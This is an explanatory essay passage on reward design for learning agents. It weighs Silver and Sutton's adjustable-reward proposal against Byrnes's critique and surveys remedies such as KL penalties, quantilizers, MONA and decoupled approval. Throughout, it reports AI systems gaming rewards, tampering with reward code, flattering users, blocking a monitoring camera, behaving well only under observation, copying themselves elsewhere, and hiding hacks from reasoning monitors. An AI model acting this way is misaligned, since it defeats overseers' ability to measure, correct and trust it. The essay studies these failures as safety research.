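Alex Turner disputes the assumption about planning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, but doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. A coach that has earned reward only by getting people to walk may come to pursue getting people to walk, and it would then have no reason to edit a log.

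The experiments with language models weaken this reassurance but don't refute it. The model in Anthropic's 2025 study sabotaged code after learning only to cheat on tests. Denison and colleagues' model rewrote its reward code although nobody had trained it to do so. It did this in only about one trial in 700, but reinforcement learning can amplify rare behaviour. An agent that once adds 24,000 steps to a log may receive more reward for that edit than for months of good advice.

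## Combining signals, user correction and limits on optimisation

Designers can respond to a flawed reward by letting users correct it or by restricting how the agent pursues it. Silver and Sutton propose user correction. In their design, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs the reward as a single number. The network can select and weight different signals for each user's goal. Users also report how satisfied they are, and their reports are used to adjust the network.

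Most other remedies either leave the reward unchanged and limit how far training can optimise it, or change which actions get credit. Each loses some of what made measured consequences attractive.

### The two-level proposal applied to fitness

Silver and Sutton call their design a *bi-level optimisation*, which is one search inside another. They give no equations, but a simple version for the fitness agent would be

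lower level: find the coaching that maximises w_H · (fall in heart rate) + w_S · (extra sleep) + w_N · (extra steps)

upper level: find the weights *w* whose coaching satisfies the user most

The lower level learns from sensor readings, which arrive all day. The upper level needs only an occasional rating, so Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning.

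Suppose the agent can coach in three ways. The table gives heart rate in beats per minute, sleep in hours and steps in thousands, and lists the weights in that order.

| Coaching | Fall in heart rate, extra sleep, extra steps | Reward, weights 1, 2, 1 | Reward, weights 1, 4, 0.5 | Reward, weights 0, 5, 0 | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reminders to walk | 1, −0.5, 6 | 6 | 2 | −2.5 | 3 |
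| Morning walks and an earlier bedtime | 2, 0.5, 2 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Praise and long lie-ins | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

With the first set of weights, the agent sends constant reminders, and the tired user rates their satisfaction at 3. The upper level then halves the weight on steps and doubles the weight on sleep. After this change, morning walks earn the most reward and satisfaction rises to 8, whereas with a fixed reward the agent would have kept sending reminders.

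But the upper level still optimises for satisfaction, and it can get a satisfaction score of 9 by rewarding sleep alone. The agent then recommends lie-ins and the user gets no fitter, so satisfaction has become the proxy. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, and the sensor-based reward as a means of raising it. On that reading, the design has the same problems as chatbots trained on ratings, including flattery.

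The upper level would also learn slowly. If the network had a hundred signals to weight and the user gave one rating a month, collecting even one rating per weight would take more than eight years. A company could pool ratings from many users, but the weights would then suit the kind of people who give ratings.

### Distress as a warning

On Google DeepMind's podcast, Silver defended the design on safety grounds, using the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. He argued that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect people's distress once it made too many paperclips and would switch to a different combination of signals. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. The essay compares this process to people revising the goals they set each other when someone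 games those goals, but says there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

How much harm such a system does depends on how fast the harm grows and how long the correction takes. OpenAI began rolling back the flattering GPT-4o within days of its release, which is roughly the kind of correction Silver describes. But staff had to override the thumbs-up ratings and A/B tests to do so, and a reward network trained on the same ratings would probably have kept rewarding the flattery.

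Silver and Sutton also suggest that the physical world would slow AI self-improvement, since a drug trial takes time however clever the agent is. This delay also postpones warnings of harm. An exercise plan that wears out a knee over three months may cause no distress in the first week, and by the end of that week the agent could have recommended it to thousands of people. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in.

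### Byrnes's critique

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would fail for agents far more capable than today's. He describes a way to game each proposed signal. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could force the user to exercise endlessly or attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. If the reward were based on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent could bribe the examiner, or steal money now in case it was useful later.

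User feedback has the same problem. An agent could force people to give good ratings, or alter people so that they show fewer signs of distress. Byrnes therefore rejects the two-level design as well, calling the set of rewards the network could choose from a "100-dimensional snake pit". A clever way of choosing does not help if every option leads to dangerous behaviour.

Byrnes also describes a failure that can occur even when the reward is correct. The kind of agent Silver and Sutton have in mind usually judges a plan by a learned estimate of future reward, because the real reward arrives only after it acts. The estimate can be wrong about plans unlike anything the agent has tried. The real reward normally corrects the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid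 an addictive drug because they expect to regret it, although taking it would feel good. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward.

Developers currently deal with misbehaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes agrees that this works and expects it to keep working for some time, but he argues that it will stop working once an agent can plan around the developers' response. Such an agent might behave well under observation while it gathered resources and copied itself elsewhere. Earlier warning signs might not help much, because developers would train them away and believe they had solved the problem.

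### Replies to Byrnes

In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton dismissed worries about threatening AIs because "they don't even exist yet", and suggested that people were treating AI as a hostile stranger. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton's own essay predicts how future agents will behave by reasoning about their algorithms, so he can do the same. This is a fair answer to Sutton's objection, but it doesn't show that Byrnes's predictions are correct.

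One commenter objected on more technical grounds that reward hacking also makes agents less useful, for example when they write papers that look good but contain false results. Developers might therefore have to solve it before they could build very capable agents, and the solution would also help with safety. Byrnes replied with an example in which someone asks an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after checking that the money is there, so pretending to succeed would bring no reward. An agent trained this way could be profitable without being safe, and the method would work only until the agent could seize the button.

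Byrnes thinks that a reward button would not produce good AI safety research, because experts' long-running disagreements suggest that they can approve convincing but wrong arguments. The commenter disagreed, arguing that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. The button seems better suited to tasks judged by a bank balance than to theories, which may take years to prove wrong.

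Another commenter suggested that training might give an agent habits and aversions instead of an explicit plan to obtain reward, which resembles Turner's view. Byrnes answered that his argument doesn't depend on this, because a ruthless agent would be just as dangerous to people whether it acted out of habit or calculated its reward.

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He now accepts that adjustable weights could be useful, but only after researchers find a family of rewards that includes at least some safe ones. He regards human social instincts as evidence that such rewards exist, although nobody knows in detail how these instincts work. He suspects that they depend partly on what a person is thinking. Almost all rewards in AI depend only on what the agent visibly does, so a penalty for lying in practice punishes getting caught. Silver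 does not appear to have published a more detailed reward design since founding Ineffable Intelligence.

### Which claims apply to current agents

Byrnes's claim that agents can game satisfaction ratings has good support, since chatbots trained on simulated approval learned to manipulate the most susceptible users. His claim that developers can usually repair such faults also fits the evidence so far. Cursor stopped its coding agent from issuing broken tool calls by counting those calls differently. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 without new ideas, and by December 2026 OpenAI's best public model cheated in under 1% of Gray Swan's runs.

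The claim that *every* adjustable reward is dangerous concerns agents with many more options than the one in the fitness table. There, the middle set of weights produces good coaching because the agent can choose only among three harmless styles. If the agent could also coerce the user or edit the log, those weights would no longer be safe. Byrnes supports the general claim with examples, not a proof, and no existing agent is capable enough to test it.

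He also predicts that agents trained mainly by reward would be indifferent to people and would only pretend to be kind. He exempts present language models, which learn most of their behaviour from human writing. An informal study at Google DeepMind is consistent with this exemption, finding that most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models seemed to come from early training on human writing and from fine-tuning on examples, not from reinforcement learning. The good behaviour of today's models is therefore weak evidence about the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build, which would learn mostly from their own experience.

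### Staying close to a trusted policy

To keep an agent close to a policy that people already trust, developers often subtract a penalty based on KL divergence:

training score = proxy reward − λ · (KL divergence from the trusted policy)

The best solution multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each output by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a trusted health coach gives ordinary advice 99% of the time and unusual advice 1% of the time, and the proxy reward is 1 for ordinary advice and 3 for unusual advice. Training raises the share of unusual advice to 7% if λ is 1, and to 97% if λ is 0.25.

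The stronger penalty prevents most of the harm when the unusual advice is to walk on an injured knee, but it also prevents most of the benefit when the advice is an odd exercise plan that works better than the usual ones. The formula treats both cases the same way, so a strong penalty brings back something like the ceiling that Silver and Sutton wanted to remove.

The penalty's effectiveness also depends on which differences it measures. Chatbot developers usually penalise differences between the two policies' outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues, who proved the guarantee for correlated proxies, penalise changes in how often the agent ends up in each situation. Suppose a single pushy message leads a user to take off their wristband for a month, and the agent's other messages are normal. The agent's outputs have hardly changed, but it now spends most of its time in a situation that was rare before.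 In their experiments, penalising changes in situations prevented reward hacking more effectively than penalising changes in outputs. The situation-based penalty is harder to calculate because the designer has to estimate how often each policy reaches each situation.

A designer can also limit selection directly. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* proposes ranking the trusted policy's actions by their proxy score and choosing at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, no action can be more than ten times as common as under the trusted policy.

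Picking at random from the top tenth helps with the rare glitches that ruined the search among 10,000 health coaches. If one coach in 1,000 has a glitch, about one in 100 of the top tenth will have one. A random pick from that tenth has an average true value of about 1.74, compared with about 0 for the highest-scoring coach. With an error-free measure, the highest-scoring coach would have had a true value of 3.85, so the safeguard gives up more than half of the possible gain. It also offers little protection when the harm is so great that even a tenfold increase in a tiny risk is unacceptable.

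### Stopping rules and separate measures

A designer with a second measure of the target can stop training when that measure stops improving, but noise in the measure can make them stop too soon. For example, if users' true fitness rises by half a point between two clinic tests, and each test has a typical error of one point, a single user's second result will be lower than the first 36% of the time. The average result for 25 users will be lower on the second test about 4% of the time.

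*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule that stops training before the true reward can start to fall. The designer must supply an upper bound on how much the proxy reward can differ from the true reward. Setting the bound too high stops training early and loses some of the possible improvement, while setting it too low removes the guarantee that training will stop in time. Meta used a simpler rule of the same kind, a ceiling on its chatbot's win rate, which it chose after one version had failed.

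A test is most informative when it uses cases that played no part in training, but the system in *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests each rule it writes on the session that produced it. The paper argues that a single reward number discards much of what users tell a recommender, so the system writes a general rule after each session with a user simulated by a language model. It then replays the session with and without the rule. If the rule makes the recommender suggest the right item sooner, the system keeps it and later trains the model to follow it.

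This method did better than existing ones on three benchmarks. But the replay uses the same session that produced the rule, so a rule that fits only one user's tastes can pass. Replaying other users' sessions would be a harder test.

### Minimum standards instead of weights

When a designer adds several rewards together, a large gain in one can offset a loss in another. In the earlier chatbot example, a flattering answer with a primary score of 0.7 beat a frank one with 0.8 because its predicted thumbs-up was higher. If the designer instead requires a primary score of at least 0.75 and maximises predicted thumbs-up among the remaining answers, the frank answer wins because the flattering one is excluded regardless of its predicted thumbs-up.

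In training, the designer usually applies such a floor to an average. The algorithm increases the weight on helpfulness when its average falls below the floor and reduces the weight when the average is above it. In 2023, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used such adjustable weights in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, but mainly to stop scores from going too high. They estimated the point at which each component of a chatbot's reward stopped tracking quality, then trained the chatbot to reach those points without exceeding them. This improved the chatbot's results on their evaluation measure. Finding those points requires a trustworthy measure of quality, at least for a while.

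An average can also hide a badly treated minority. If 98% of users get answers that score 0.77 and 2% get answers that score 0, the average is about 0.755, which is above the floor of 0.75. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to give harmful encouragement to a group of that size. Separate floors for different groups would help if the designer could identify the groups. Setting them would probably take a lot of work, given that the building managers struggled to list their requirements for a cooling plant.

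### Short-horizon training with foresighted approval

Many serious hacks take several steps, with an early action that seems pointless until it pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", remove the later payoff from the early action's credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step *t* gets credit for everything that follows:

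ordinary credit = r_t + r_(t+1) + r_(t+2) + …

MONA credit = r_t + a_t

Here r_t is the immediate reward and a_t is an overseer's approval of the action. The overseer may think far ahead and approve an action because it should be useful later. The agent gets no extra reward if the action later proves useful in a way the overseer did not foresee.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. A good program has a 60% chance of passing strict tests and is certain to pass trivial ones. Ordinary training gives writing the tests an average credit of 0.6 if they are strict and 1 if they are trivial, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, a reviewer might give strict tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.2. The agent then learns to write strict tests, even though its programs will fail more often.

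Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings. The first was a programming task like this example. In the second, a language model reviewed loan applications in two steps, and under ordinary training it learned to pass hidden information about the applicants from the first step to the second. The third was a small grid world where a camera was supposed to stop the agent from pushing too many boxes into a hole. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box. MONA prevented the multi-step hack in all three settings. It doesn't prevent hacks that increase reward within a single step, such as flattery in one reply.

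In a blog post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict. Silver and Sutton want nearly the opposite. They hope agents will discover strategies that people underrate. Byrnes points out this contrast between two groups that worked at the same company. He considers MONA too limiting for the most capable agents, because creative long-term plans are what make an agent both useful and dangerous.

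*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid-world experiment, discusses how MONA's protection may weaken as approval comes to depend on results. If the reviewer approves tests only after the program has passed them, trivial tests earn the most approval and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. Basing approval on a very accurate forecast of the outcome would have much the same effect. MONA therefore needs humans to judge actions before the consequences are known, which is the kind of reward that grounded signals were supposed to replace.

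### Feedback on actions that the agent did not take

MONA does not stop an agent from corrupting its feedback within a single step. In 2020, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent carries out one action and asks a supervisor about another, which it draws separately from the same policy. Training uses the supervisor's answer to adjust only the action the agent asked about.

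Suppose a health agent gives good advice half the time and tampers with the feedback system the other half. Good advice deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering makes every approval given at that moment register as 10.

| | Average approval for advice | Average approval for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Feedback on a separately drawn action | 5.5 | 5 |

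In the second row, tampering inflates the score of whichever action the agent happened to ask about. Both actions benefit equally, so training favours the one with the higher real approval. Uesato and colleagues proved that the method gives the right incentives for a broad class of corrupted feedback, and it also worked in simulated 3D environments where agents could tamper with their feedback.

The proof does not cover corruption that depends on the question. If the agent could make the system approve only tampering, the method would fail. Frequent tampering also slows learning. In the example, the advantage of advice is 0.5, but it would shrink to 0.1 if the agent tampered 90% of the time.

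For measured signals, a more basic problem is that decoupled approval protects the feedback by replacing measurement with the supervisor's judgement. Nobody can measure how a user's heart rate responded to advice the user never received, so the supervisor has to judge the advice by its likely effects.

### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent could also treat its reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* in 2017. They assume that the designer chose a reward because it produced good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. The agent then applies Bayes' rule:

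P(true goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true goal, design situations) · P(true goal)

Suppose a designer writes a reward of one point per 1,000 daily steps after studying users who walk no more than 9,000. The table shows three goals that would have led to this reward.

| Possible true goal | Value of 9,000 steps | Value of 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every extra 1,000 steps is worth 1 | 9 | 20 |
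| Steps beyond 9,000 are worth nothing | 9 | 9 |
| Each 1,000 steps beyond 9,000 does 1 point of harm | 9 | −2 |

An agent that takes the reward literally recommends 20,000 steps. If the agent considers all three goals equally likely, both plans have an average value of 9, so uncertainty about the goal doesn't by itself favour either plan. The agent also has to be cautious, for example by choosing the 9,000-step plan because its worst case is better.

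Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world. The designer had set rewards for crossing grass and dirt but never considered lava. On new maps that contained lava, the agent that followed the stated reward literally would often cross it, while the agent that treated the reward as evidence usually went around.

The method depends on the list of possible goals. If the designer leaves out the possibility that too much walking causes injuries, the agent has no reason to avoid 20,000 steps. Considering every possible goal is impractical outside small environments. A cautious agent will also avoid many new situations that are harmless or good, so it too might reject an unusual exercise plan.

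### Gaming the penalty

A designer who knows of a particular hack can simply penalise it. But the agent can avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by hiding it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose it when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, breaking the rule pays if

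(increase in the chance of success) · (reward for success) > (chance of getting caught) · (penalty)

If success is rewarded with 1, getting caught is penalised by 2, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, then breaking it raises the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 10%. Since training can also teach the agent to evade the monitor, Baum argues that more training may make it less safe. A better monitor helps, but it starts a contest in which even one loss might be unacceptable for developers. Baum adds that ordinary safety training may not solve this, because an agent that can recognise such training could learn to obey the rules only during it.

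Google observed something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

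If the 26% increase is a fair estimate of the change in the number of hacks, the figures work out as follows.

| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Someone relying on the model's reasoning would have counted 10% fewer hacks, when there were actually 26% more. A search for suspicious words would have shown an even larger apparent drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention hacks less.

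OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had earlier found the same pattern in a deliberate experiment that added a monitor of the model's reasoning to its reward. Light optimisation produced agents that were more capable and better behaved, but under heavy optimisation the agents kept hacking at a significant rate and hid their intentions.

This result also complicates Byrnes's hope for rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking. Written reasoning is only one way to observe a model's thinking, but training against any other way might teach the model to defeat that too. OpenAI's researchers suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by leaving the reasoning out of the reward and tolerating some misbehaviour they could otherwise train away. Google likewise does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, so that people can still use it to find hacks that the reward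 missed.
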